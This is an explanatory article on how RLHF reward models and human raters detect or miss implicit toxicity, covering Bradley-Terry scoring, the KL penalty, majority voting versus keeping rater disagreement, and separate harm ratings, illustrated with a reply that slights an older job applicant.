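# Catching subtle toxicity with reward models and human feedback

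## Implicit toxicity and how a reward model scores a reply

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chat model using people's comparisons of its replies, usually two at a time. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those comparisons, and then train the chat model to earn high scores from it. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the method to goals that are hard to specify, where people can pick the better answer but cannot write down the rule. Courtesy and the avoidance of harm are goals of this kind. Whether RLHF makes a model less toxic depends on the reward model giving toxic replies lower scores, and a swear word is much easier to detect than a slight that the reader has to infer.

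### Explicit and implicit toxicity

Explicit toxicity is abuse recognisable from its wording, such as slurs, insults and open threats. Implicit toxicity is text that demeans, excludes or threatens through what it implies, without openly abusive words. Later researchers mostly take this distinction from *Understanding Abuse* (Waseem, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), which likens it to the one linguists draw between denotation, a term's literal meaning, and connotation, the associations a culture attaches to it.

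The line between explicit and implicit toxicity is blurry in practice. Researchers have usually counted a text as explicit if it contains a slur or profanity, but *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) warns that this keyword test does not match what linguists or ordinary readers mean by "explicit". *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (2022), a study of posts about COVID-19, uses a better rule. It counts a post as explicit if someone with no general knowledge of the pandemic could tell it was abusive from its profanity, insults or rudeness, and as implicit otherwise. By that rule, 85% of the abusive posts in one dataset were explicit, compared with 8% in a sample from another, although the two datasets shared their pandemic vocabulary.

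Implicit toxicity takes several overlapping forms. Insinuation suggests an accusation without stating it, as when someone calls the timing of a colleague's promotion "interesting". A stereotype pins a trait on someone because of their group, and the trait may be flattering. *MDIT-Bench* (2025), a toxicity test for models that handle both images and text, notes that implicit toxicity can even be positive in sentiment. Sarcasm can also look like praise. Waseem and colleagues cite a comment admiring someone's intelligence, which reads as a compliment until one learns that it was a response to a beauty pageant contestant's poor answer. Euphemism replaces a slur with an innocent word whose hidden meaning outsiders miss.

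Neutral-sounding arguments for keeping a group out are probably the hardest form of implicit toxicity to identify. *ToxiFrench* (2025), a benchmark of French online comments, has two categories that fit such arguments. "Deceptive benevolence" covers hateful proposals in a polite or concerned tone, and "pseudo-rational manipulation" covers those made to look scientific or logical. Searching by vocabulary will miss most of this material. *Latent Hatred* (2021), a collection of 22,584 Twitter posts focused on hate groups, has an expletive rate of 3.2%, compared with 73.9% for an earlier Twitter collection built around offensive terms.

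All these forms depend on information outside the text. In *RAGing Against Misogyny*, Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues (2026) measured how much adding such information helps a model detect implicit misogyny. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open language model from Meta, on 1,120 Italian Facebook comments that annotators had labelled as implicitly misogynistic. With English instructions, the model detected misogyny in 77.1% of the comments when given the comment alone, and in 89.1% when also given the headline of the news story under which it had appeared. With Italian instructions, the headline gave a smaller gain, from 83.8% to 86.5%. The best result, 92.3%, came when the researchers retrieved passages from feminist scholarship and added them to the prompt.

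Every comment in the test was misogynistic, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. The extra context may simply have made this model more likely to answer yes. Results on a second dataset, which is in English and contains more slurs, count somewhat against that explanation. There the model caught 96.6% from the text alone and only 72.3% with the feminist passages added. Background knowledge seems to help most when the wording is least explicit, although Crescenzi and colleagues point out that the two datasets also differ in language.

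Human readers, too, bring different knowledge to a text, and they disagree about what counts as abuse. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (Hosseini Moghaddam, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) reports that even researchers have not reached a consensus.

### Two replies about an older applicant

Suppose a user asks a chat model whether to hire an older applicant for an office job, and the model writes two replies. Reply A is fluent and useful. It suggests checking the applicant's record against the job description and proposes good interview questions, but adds that someone on the team will need the patience to teach "people that age" the software. Reply B gives much of the same advice more plainly and contains no slight against older people.

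Reply A slights the applicant without using any offensive words. It implies that people of the applicant's age are slow with software and frustrating to teach, and that this applicant will be too, though the user has said nothing to suggest it. Because the conversation is about whether to hire the applicant, this is also an argument against hiring them. *A Just and Comprehensive Strategy for Using NLP to Address Online Abuse* (2019) counts condescension and benevolent stereotyping as subtle abuse, and says they can hurt some people as much as overt abuse does.

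If the user had mentioned that the applicant asked for software training, the advice to set aside time for it would be sensible, though "people that age" would still grate. The slight takes up one clause of what is otherwise the better answer, which makes it hard for a rater (a person who compares or labels replies) to choose between the two.

### From raters' choices to a score

RLHF begins with a chat model that developers have already trained to answer questions by imitating good example answers. They sample two or more replies to each of many prompts, and raters choose between the replies. Each choice yields a preference pair, which consists of two replies to one prompt and a record of which one the rater preferred. Some developers also let raters declare a tie, according to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The developers fit the reward model to these pairs. The chat model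 then answers another batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set this pattern, using 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final stage. Recipes have since grown. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from 2024, uses about a million preference pairs, and Lambert describes the leading models of 2026 as products of many rounds of training. Those rounds now combine RLHF with reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. People, or a model that predicts what people would say, still have to judge whether a remark about age is demeaning, because no program can check that.

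The reward model usually starts as a copy of the question-answering model, with a small added layer that converts the network's internal state at the end of the text into one number, the score. Its input is the prompt and the reply together, so it scores the remark about age in the context of the question about hiring.

To get from choices to numbers, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It treats each reply as having a hidden strength, which raters' choices reflect with some noise:

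P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

P is the probability that a rater picks reply A over reply B, and r(A) and r(B) are the scores the reward model gives the two replies. The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. Its formula is sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where e is about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5.

If the reward model scores reply A 1.8 and reply B 1.0, the gap is 0.8. Sigmoid(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts that 69 raters in 100 would choose A. Training minimizes the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater noticed the slight and chose B, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17, and the correction to the gap is more than twice as strong because the prediction was further off. Over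 many comparisons of the same two replies, the gap would settle at the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A. If 70 raters in 100 preferred A, that would be ln(70/30), or about 0.85.

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both leaves it at 0.69, so a score of 1.8 means that the reply ranks above one that scored 1.0, not that it is acceptable. Each preference pair also records only one judgment on two whole replies, so the record is the same whether the rater overlooked the remark about age or noticed it and decided that the interview questions made up for it.

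### The training objective

With the reward model in place, the last stage searches for the version of the chat model that makes this quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, π is the model in training, y is its reply, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. E is the average over prompts and the replies π produces. The starting model, π₀, is kept frozen for comparison, and both models are treated as sets of probabilities over possible replies. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them, which is the average, over replies from π, of the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability for the reply to π₀'s. It is zero when both models give each reply the same probability, and it grows as π gives more probability to replies that π₀ would rarely produce.

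Beta (β) is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty for this drift. Developers penalize drift because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a model that moves far from its starting point as it is trained for a higher score can lose quality it had before. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes the usual implementation, which subtracts β times the logarithm of the probability ratio from the reward.

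To see the effect of β, suppose the starting model writes only replies A and B, each half the time, and the scores stay at 1.8 and 1.0. Lambert derives the exact solution to the objective, in which each reply's new probability is proportional to its old one multiplied by e^(r/β). With β at 1, reply A's share rises from 50% to 69%, the same split that the reward model predicts among raters. With β at 0.2, it rises to 98%. The average reward then rises from 1.4 to 1.79, and subtracting the divergence penalty of 0.12 gives an objective of 1.67. A reward model that predicts a divided group of raters quite accurately can therefore produce a chat model that makes the remark about age nearly every time.

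The penalty measures distance from the starting model, so it doesn't specifically guard against the remark. If the starting model already writes about older people this way, the penalty helps to preserve that behavior.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method, trains the chat model on the same preference pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, so the chat model's own probabilities act as an implicit reward model. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that these implicit reward models rely more on superficial wording than separate ones do, which may make them worse at catching toxicity in innocent wording.

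### Reward models, toxicity classifiers and guard models

Two other kinds of scorer also read chat replies, and it is easy to confuse them with reward models.

A toxicity classifier estimates how likely a text is to be toxic. Developers train it on individual texts that people have labelled, and its score can be interpreted without comparing the text to another. The kinds of toxicity it can catch depend heavily on those labels. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), a study of ways to make language models less toxic, measured implicit toxicity with ToxiGen-RoBERTa, a classifier tuned for that purpose, because the more general Detoxify had learnt mostly from explicit examples. Classifiers work on finished text. Platforms can run them over posts, developers can filter training data with them, and researchers can use them to grade models, as in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026),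 which used Google's Perspective API.

A guard model is a language model trained to check prompts or replies against safety categories or written rules. It typically runs alongside the chat model in the finished product. A general-purpose language model can do similar work if its prompt includes the rules. *Jagged Judges* (2026) studies how stable such verdicts are. The model receives a written toxicity policy and a text, and either answers "toxic" or "not toxic" or gives a rating from 1 to 5. The policy's entry for implicit toxicity covers coded language and "seemingly neutral statements" that marginalise a group.

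| Scorer | Training data | Output | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Preference pairs | One number, meaningful only in comparison with other replies | During training, on each sampled reply |
| Toxicity classifier | Single texts with toxicity labels | Estimated probability that the text is toxic | On finished text, in moderation, data filtering and evaluation |
| Guard model | Prompts and replies with labels for safety categories or rules | A verdict, often with the category | In use, before a prompt reaches the chat model or a reply reaches the user |

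A reward model gives reply A a single score for both the slight and the good advice, so the advice can outweigh the slight. A classifier or guard model judges only toxicity, so the interview questions don't count in the reply's favor. It still has to detect the implication in "people that age".

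## Who judges the replies, and what happens when they disagree

A reward model can learn that the remark about "people that age" is demeaning only if the raters' judgements reflect that. Some raters will miss the remark, and others will notice it but consider it harmless or even thoughtful. When developers collect several judgements on the same reply, they usually merge them into one label by majority vote, which discards any minority objection before training.

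### Three votes on one remark

Suppose three raters check reply A for anything demeaning, and each has a 0.4 chance of flagging the remark, independently of the others. A majority flags it if exactly two raters do or all three do:

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.288 + 0.064 = 0.352

Majority voting therefore catches the remark 35% of the time, slightly less often than a single rater would. A rule that accepts a flag from any one rater fails only when all three miss the remark, which has a probability of 0.6³, or 0.216, so it catches the remark 78% of the time.

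The more sensitive rule also produces many more false alarms. Suppose each rater has a 0.05 chance of flagging a harmless reply, and 50 replies in a batch of 1,000 contain a slight. On average, the rules would give these results:

| Rule | Slights caught, of 50 | Harmless replies flagged, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| One rater decides | 20 | 48 |
| Majority of three | 18 | 7 |
| Any one of three | 39 | 135 |

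Under the any-rater rule, more than three-quarters of the flagged replies are harmless. A chat model trained on those labels might learn to avoid giving any advice about older workers. Majority voting filters out stray flags very well, but it also discards correct flags when only one perceptive rater notices the problem.

Hiring more raters makes the majority rule worse, because each rater is more likely to miss the remark than to flag it. A majority of five catches the remark 32% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2%. These figures assume that raters err independently. If all three always gave the same answer, both rules would catch the remark 40% of the time.

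Merging votes also distorts preference pairs. Suppose 60% of raters choose reply A and the other 40%, who object to the remark, choose reply B. A reward model fitted to many individual votes would learn a score gap of ln(60/40), or 0.41, in A's favor. If it were fitted to the majority votes of groups of three raters, which A wins 65% of the time, the gap would be 0.61. With groups of 101, it would be nearly 4, as if almost nobody had objected. Collecting one vote per pair avoids this exaggeration, though the reward model still scores the larger group's choice higher.

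### Where raters disagree

People often disagree about whether text is harmful. In HateXplain, a public collection of 20,148 posts, three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. They disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined 950 disputed posts in the test set. On 405 of them (42.6%), the raters differed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive. On the other 545, at least one rater had called the post normal. Those cases are closer to subtle toxicity, where one reader objects and another sees nothing wrong.

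Muhumuza and colleagues then trained a small language model, BERT, to label the posts. The version trained on majority labels was right on 80% of unanimous posts and 58% of disputed ones. Training on the split of votes made almost no difference. Another version, which predicted the answers of each of 106 raters separately and averaged them, did worse on disputed posts, at 55%. Accuracy is an awkward measure for disputed posts because it requires one correct answer. The difference in confidence may matter more. On posts at the boundary between hateful and offensive, the majority-trained model's average confidence in its wrong answers was 0.71, compared with 0.50 for the version that predicted raters separately.

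People also disagree about chat replies. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender. Each of the 1,761 replies had about three raters, and their scores differed in 85.3% of cases, although even a 4 and a 5 on the five-point scale count as a disagreement. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. Raters also found toxicity in 20.8% of the replies they considered emotionally aware, so a reply can be both warm and demeaning, as reply A is.

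Three or so raters per reply are too few to show how opinion divides. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 American raters judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. After removing 19 raters for poor work, they had 104 judgements on every conversation. Just over 60% of the judgements were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and the rest "unsure". In a larger DICES set, raters from the United States and India judged 990 conversations.

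*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) introduced DIVE, a dataset that applies the same approach to AI-generated images, with about 32 raters for each of 1,000 prompt-image pairs. PRISM recruited about 1,300 people from many countries, but each rated only their own conversations with chatbots. The data can therefore show that one group gives lower ratings than another on average, but not that two people disagree about the same reply.

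In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) compared these three datasets with five others. They grouped raters by country into cultural zones, using a map that political scientists drew from the World Values Survey. They then tested whether a rater's zone helped predict safety ratings after accounting for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. It did in six of the eight datasets, including PRISM and the larger DICES set, but not in DIVE.

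Adding the cultural zone reduced the unexplained variation between raters by an average of only 4.6% across all eight datasets (1.1% in PRISM and 6.5% in DICES). Broad cultural background therefore does not account for most of the differences between raters, and a developer who recruits by country alone will miss those differences.

Small average effects can still change the label on particular items. Saakyan and colleagues also sorted countries into four broad groups by their values, then counted the items that exactly one group would probably call unsafe and the others would probably call safe. These made up roughly 10% of items in most of the datasets and 13.9% in DIVE. Raising the required probability from 0.5 to 0.7 reduced the share to about 3%. Some of the estimates also rest on as few as three votes from a group on an item. I would treat 3% to 10% as a rough range for how often a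 culturally narrow panel misses something another group would flag.

### Experts and lay raters

Asking specialists instead of crowdworkers changes the labels. Each conversation in the DICES set of 350 also has a safety label from an in-house expert, which was then checked by a pool of five other experts. The expert label and the crowd's majority disagreed on 34% of the conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% of all conversations, while the reverse happened in only 4%. If the experts were right, majority voting missed many unsafe conversations. But these experts also write the guidelines for raters, so they may agree with each other partly because they follow the same guidelines.

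Experts can disagree badly even when they share a scoring guide. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then used the same detailed guide to rate each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy and potential harm. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the fraction of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between replies. The results ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and researchers usually regard anything below 0.40 as poor.

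Disagreement among the psychiatrists was among the highest on replies about suicide, where mistakes could be fatal. Their scores deviated by an average of 0.60 points on these replies, compared with 0.46 on replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The difference is statistically significant but modest.

Raters agreed least on whether a reply made clear the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist, who gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, explained in interviews that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave a 2 in 96% of cases, so averaging their scores usually produces a 3, which matches neither standard.

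The study had only three psychiatrists, so it cannot show how common such disagreements are in the profession. The intraclass correlation also falls when a rater gives nearly everything the same score, as the first psychiatrist did. But the interviews suggest that carelessness did not cause the disagreement, and expertise in psychiatry does not determine how a chatbot should treat its users.

### Error or a difference in values

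Raters sometimes disagree because some of them misread the instructions, lost concentration or rushed to finish. If such errors explained most disagreements, majority voting would be a sensible way to resolve them.

Substantial disagreement remained in DICES even after Aroyo and colleagues removed raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. However, they acknowledge that researchers still need better ways to separate sincere differences from mistakes and badly designed tasks.

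Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to separate them by reconstructing the rules that raters seem to follow. They call the result an annotator policy model. An AI model marks which concepts from a list, such as a false claim or a change of subject, appear in each conversation. A simple algorithm then looks for combinations that predict when a particular rater answers "unsafe". The output is a short list of rules that a person can read and compare with another rater's.

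Applying the method to the 350 DICES conversations revealed several causes of disagreement. Some raters flagged conversations because the user was offensive, although their task was to judge the chatbot's last reply. Clearer instructions should reduce this error. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful claim, and the guidelines did not make clear whether changing the subject was enough.

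Different groups of raters also disagreed. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot responded warmly before moving on to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Better instructions could make the two groups give the same label, but only by telling one group to apply the other's standard.

These rules are approximations. They predicted five AI judges' labels with 71% to 83% accuracy, and people may be less consistent. The method also depends on its list of concepts. If the list has no entry for implying that older people learn slowly, the method cannot reveal that a rater objects to this.

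HateXplain allows a different test, because its raters highlighted the words that justified their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues compared pairs of raters who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. In 58% of these pairs, the words that both raters highlighted made up at least half of all the words that either highlighted. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. These raters had evidently read the same passage and judged it differently, and inattention does not easily explain that. But the test covers only posts that every rater found harmful in some way, so we cannot use it to determine whether a rater who passes reply A missed the remark or noticed it and considered it acceptable.

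To find out whether a rater overlooked a toxic remark or considered it harmless, someone has to ask. DIVE collected free-form comments in which raters explain their judgements. A developer could also point to the remark and ask the rater to judge the reply again. A rater who had overlooked it might change the answer, while one who considered it harmless probably would not, although pointing it out could push some raters into agreeing that it is toxic.

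Working conditions may also affect a rater's judgement. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress or exposure to distressing material could change which replies raters prefer. Random good and bad days would largely cancel out over many votes, but a shift in the same direction across a whole workforce would not, and measuring agreement between raters would not reveal it. For example, if a morning spent reviewing violent posts lowered each rater's chance of flagging the remark about age from 40% to 30%, a majority of three would catch it 22% of the time instead of 35%.

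This is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer five testable predictions, an audit procedure and a plan for a pilot study, but no new data from raters. Testing the idea properly would require records of what raters had seen earlier, how long they had worked and when they took breaks. Developers rarely release these records.

### Changing who rates

If panels miss slights because of who sits on them, the obvious fix is to recruit different people. Saakyan and colleagues recommend balancing raters by cultural background as well as by age, gender and ethnicity. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend that members of a targeted community review the content about it. They cite Fleisig and colleagues (2023), who argue that the majority can be systematically wrong when the group a statement targets is a minority among the raters.

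Recruitment helps much less if the majority rule stays in place. Suppose a fifth of raters are older people who notice the remark about "people that age" with probability 0.8, and the rest notice it with probability 0.3. The average is still 0.4, so a randomly chosen panel of three catches the remark 35% of the time by majority vote. Reserving one place for an older rater raises this only to 43%, because that rater still needs a second vote. Under the any-rater rule, the panel with the reserved place catches the remark 90% of the time.

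Asking people to read abuse aimed at their own community can harm them, so Muhumuza and colleagues call for proper pay, voluntary participation, clear warnings and mental-health support. One older rater also can't represent older people in general. In the study by Ali and colleagues, agreement was equally weak among women and among men, at 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

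### Keeping the votes

Another option is to stop merging the votes. Ali and colleagues tested this by using direct preference optimisation to train seven small language models (1 to 14 billion parameters) on differently processed versions of the same ratings. They then measured how much the average toxicity score of the models' replies fell.

| Treatment of the ratings | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
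| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous replies | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating also provides more training examples, which could explain part of its advantage. The extra examples don't explain why averaging beat majority voting, since both leave one label per reply. One rater's strong objection changes an average but often leaves a majority label the same. Discarding disputed replies did worst, perhaps because it removes subtle cases along with careless ratings.

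I think this is the best direct evidence here for keeping disagreement in the training data, but the prompts all concerned gender, the models were small, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the toxicity of the replies. Its scores agreed with human experts 85% of the time. If it misses implicit toxicity, it would also miss any failure to reduce it. The HateXplain experiment is another reason for caution, because keeping the split of votes did not improve accuracy there.

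Most replies that a reward model scores during training will have no human votes at all. A model can try to predict how the votes would have divided. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained AI judges to compare two replies and state what share of people would prefer the second. One of their methods needs only a single vote per comparison. The judge states a probability p and receives this reward:

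1 − (p − y)²

Here y is 1 if the voter chose the second reply and 0 otherwise. Suppose 40% of voters would choose it. A judge that states 0.4 receives an average reward of 0.76, while a judge that sides with the majority and states 0 receives 0.60. If the true share is q, the average reward changes with p at a rate of 2(q − p), so it is highest when the judge reports the actual split, p = q.

With this method, a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B had a mean squared error of 0.076 against the measured vote shares, down from 0.126 when the researchers simply asked the untrained model for its confidence. Rescaling the untrained model's confidence, which takes much less compute, reduced the error to 0.084.

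The votes in Li and colleagues' work came from another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing a range of invented people. Saakyan and colleagues give a reason to distrust such simulated votes. They asked four AI models to predict how raters from four cultural groups would judge a text. On the one dataset that covered all four groups, the models did not consistently beat a rule of always answering "unsafe". These models were small or inexpensive, and stronger ones may do better. Li and colleagues show that a judge can learn a distribution of votes, but someone would have to repeat their work with real votes to show that it can learn the human distribution.

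Predicting how raters will split would be useful even if the reward stayed the same. Jafari and colleagues suggest treating disagreement as a reason for human review or more cautious behavior. A developer could send replies with a predicted 60-40 split to a specialist and score the rest with the reward model.

### Juries and rules for individual raters

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, goes further by modelling each rater individually. The developer specifies a jury, for example one that is half older people, and the system predicts how its members would vote. In the earlier example, if the jury mirrored the rater pool, an expected 40% of jurors would vote "demeaning". If it had equal numbers of older and younger raters, the expected share would be 55%, enough to reverse the verdict. The jury's composition is explicit, so other people can question it.

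The approach needs a record of who each rater is, which HateXplain lacks, so Muhumuza and colleagues did not test it. Their own model predicted each rater's answers separately but then averaged them with equal weight, which brings back much of the majority's influence and leaves little benefit from modelling raters separately.

Annotator policy models could be a more readable alternative. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES had rules for conversations that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. They propose adding those rules to the majority's list. This resembles the any-rater rule, with groups in place of individuals, and it carries the same risk of false alarms because the added rules can only make the system flag more text. But a developer can read each rule and reject any that seem to come from a misunderstanding.

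### Whose judgement counts

In all of these methods, the developer decides how much each judgement counts by choosing the raters, the experts, the jury or the number of votes needed to flag a reply. Jafari and colleagues argue that even averaging is a policy choice, because it determines which mistakes a system makes and who suffers from them. They point out that patients, carers and community health workers may judge a reply differently from psychiatrists, and also have a claim to be heard.

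The developer might ask older job-seekers, hiring managers, employment lawyers or a random sample of users to judge the remark about "people that age". Better data can show how each group would vote and how often its members misread the task, but the developer must still decide whether an older applicant's objection should outweigh the approval of two people who found the interview questions helpful.

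## What raters are asked: overall preference or specific harm

If raters are asked only "which reply is better?", a rater who dislikes reply A's remark about "people that age" but still finds that reply more useful overall will choose it. The preference pair will not record the rater's objection.

### A choice without its reason

Suppose raters think the interview questions make reply A 1.2 points better than reply B, measured on the reward model's scale, but take off 0.5 points for the slight, which leaves A ahead by 0.7. Sigmoid(0.7) is about 0.67, so about 67% of raters choose A, and a reward model fitted to their choices learns to score A 0.7 points higher. It would learn the same difference if raters saw no slight and thought the interview questions made A only 0.7 points better.

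Different reactions can produce nearly the same votes. If 40% of raters noticed the remark and took off 1.25 points, while the other 60% missed it, about 66% would choose A. A developer looking at the totals could not tell whether all the raters disapproved mildly or a minority disapproved strongly.

The missing reason matters because the chat model can write replies other than these two. A version of reply A that kept the interview questions but dropped the slight would be 1.2 points better than reply B. A reward model that had learnt the 0.5-point penalty would score this version above both A and B, and training would push the chat model towards it. If the reward model has learnt only that A beats B by 0.7 points, it has no basis for preferring the version without the slight.

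Other preference pairs could supply that basis. If two replies give equally good advice and one contains the slight, they differ only by the 0.5-point penalty, and about 62% of raters choose the clean one. Enough pairs like this would let the reward model learn the penalty separately from the value of the advice. But slights may appear mostly in the more fluent replies, in which case the votes reward fluency and slights together. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that RLHF can amplify a bias that accompanies quality when raters choose on quality, although no one has shown that this happens naturally.

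### What public votes reward

Researchers have tried to infer raters' reasons from the preference labels they left. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) looks for a short list of written principles that would explain a set of labels. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) apply a more statistical method to seven preference datasets. They turn both replies in a pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one from the other. A small neural network then re-expresses the difference using a few of 32 possible features. A language model describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", and a regression estimates how much the feature changes a reply's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

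In votes from LMArena, a public site where users choose between replies from two models, refusing the user's request lowered a reply's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points. Movva and colleagues checked the pairs where this feature was strongest and found that one reply correctly refused a toxic request while the other often produced unsafe content. The voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe reply. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI developer Anthropic, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points. A developer who mixes the two datasets may therefore be training on contradictory preferences.

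Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the LMArena votes. It chose the right reply on only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a standard test where random guessing would score 25%. When they reversed the labels on just the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model, its accuracy on those questions rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on the test's other subjects.

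These are openly unsafe replies, and the difference between refusing and complying is easy to see. One demeaning clause changes a reply much less. The features also captured only about two-thirds of what a full reward model could learn about the votes, so the analysis could easily miss a weak or rare influence. If both replies contain the demeaning clause, or neither does, no method of analysis can learn anything about its effect from the vote.

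### Separate questions about help and harm

The remedy of asking about harm separately dates back to at least 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic collected the HH-RLHF dataset. In some conversations, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful of two replies. In others, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), also from Anthropic, used choices of the more harmful reply to train a separate harmlessness model, which scores more harmful replies lower.

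A rater who has noticed the slight and is asked which reply is more harmful can pick reply A, no matter how good its interview questions are. But in HH-RLHF, the type of conversation determined which question raters answered. A sincere request for hiring advice belonged in the helpful part, where raters weren't asked about harm. If raters there judged usefulness alone, A's lead would be the full 1.2 points instead of 0.7, and 77% would choose it. Separating the questions helps only if raters answer both about the same pair of replies.

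*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audited the dataset and found signs of this gap. Prompts containing "old" or "young" were more common in the helpful part, while those containing "Muslim" or "Jewish" were more common in the harmless part. The word count is only weak evidence, since "old" can describe a car as well as a person. Still, the harmless part consists of attempts to provoke the model, and its vocabulary leans towards slurs and crime, so a polite remark about an older applicant would be unusual there.

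The audit also shows a limit of comparisons. When both replies are harmful, the rater can still choose the less harmful one, and the dataset records it as the "harmless" choice. Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 of these preferred replies and judged 43.7% of them harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed to answer properly, for instance by repeating the question. Only 11.8% were what the dataset's creators wanted, either a refusal or a useful explanation of the harm. The auditors did the labelling themselves and counted a reply as acceptable only if it declined to go along with the provocation. Even so, a reward model trained on these pairs could learn to favour less insulting stereotypes or useless answers.

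Anthropic let crowdworkers indicate how strongly they preferred a reply, and discarded comparisons at the weakest setting. This filters out guesses, but it may have removed subtle cases too. For example, it would remove a comparison in which the rater noticed the remark about age but thought it made the reply only slightly worse.

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers wrote separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, and collected a safety label in the safety stage. They excluded pairs in which the rater preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, because they expected people to prefer safer replies. This rule would keep the reward model from learning to prefer the unsafe reply in such a pair, but it would also discard an example of usefulness outweighing harm, which is the conflict the developer needs to see.

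*Safer or Luckier?* (2025), a study of AI safety judges, asked its human annotators only which of two replies was safer, with no option to declare a tie. A forced choice like this can be sensitive even when most raters miss the harm. Suppose 40% of raters notice the slight in reply A and choose B as safer, and the rest guess evenly. B then gets 70% of individual votes and wins a majority of three 78% of the time. If the raters instead flagged replies one at a time, a majority of three would catch the slight 35% of the time.

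B's share depends heavily on whether raters who miss the slight guess evenly between the two replies. They may instead assume the more polished reply is safer. If they choose A three times out of four, B's share falls to 55%. If they always choose A, it falls to 40%, and the harmlessness score would favor the reply with the slight.

Asking raters for a second comparison adds only one answer per pair, but getting good answers takes more work. For most categories in *Safer or Luckier?*, trained in-house annotators judged each pair three times, with the majority deciding, and senior experts checked the results.

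### One judgement per rule

"More harmful" is still a broad question. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) divided it into short rules to train Sparrow, a research chatbot from DeepMind. One of Sparrow's 23 rules prohibits stereotypes and other harmful generalisations about groups, and others cover microaggressions and insults. A rater saw one rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it, and reported whether it had. If a rater reported that reply A broke the stereotype rule, the record would include the reason for the judgement, which an overall preference leaves out.

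Glaese and colleagues tested whether specific rules were better than one general rule against harmful statements. They collected 1,078 conversations with an early version of the chatbot, and raters then judged each conversation again under the general rule and every specific one. Agreement between raters, corrected for chance, was 0.53 on whether a conversation broke any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it broke the general rule.

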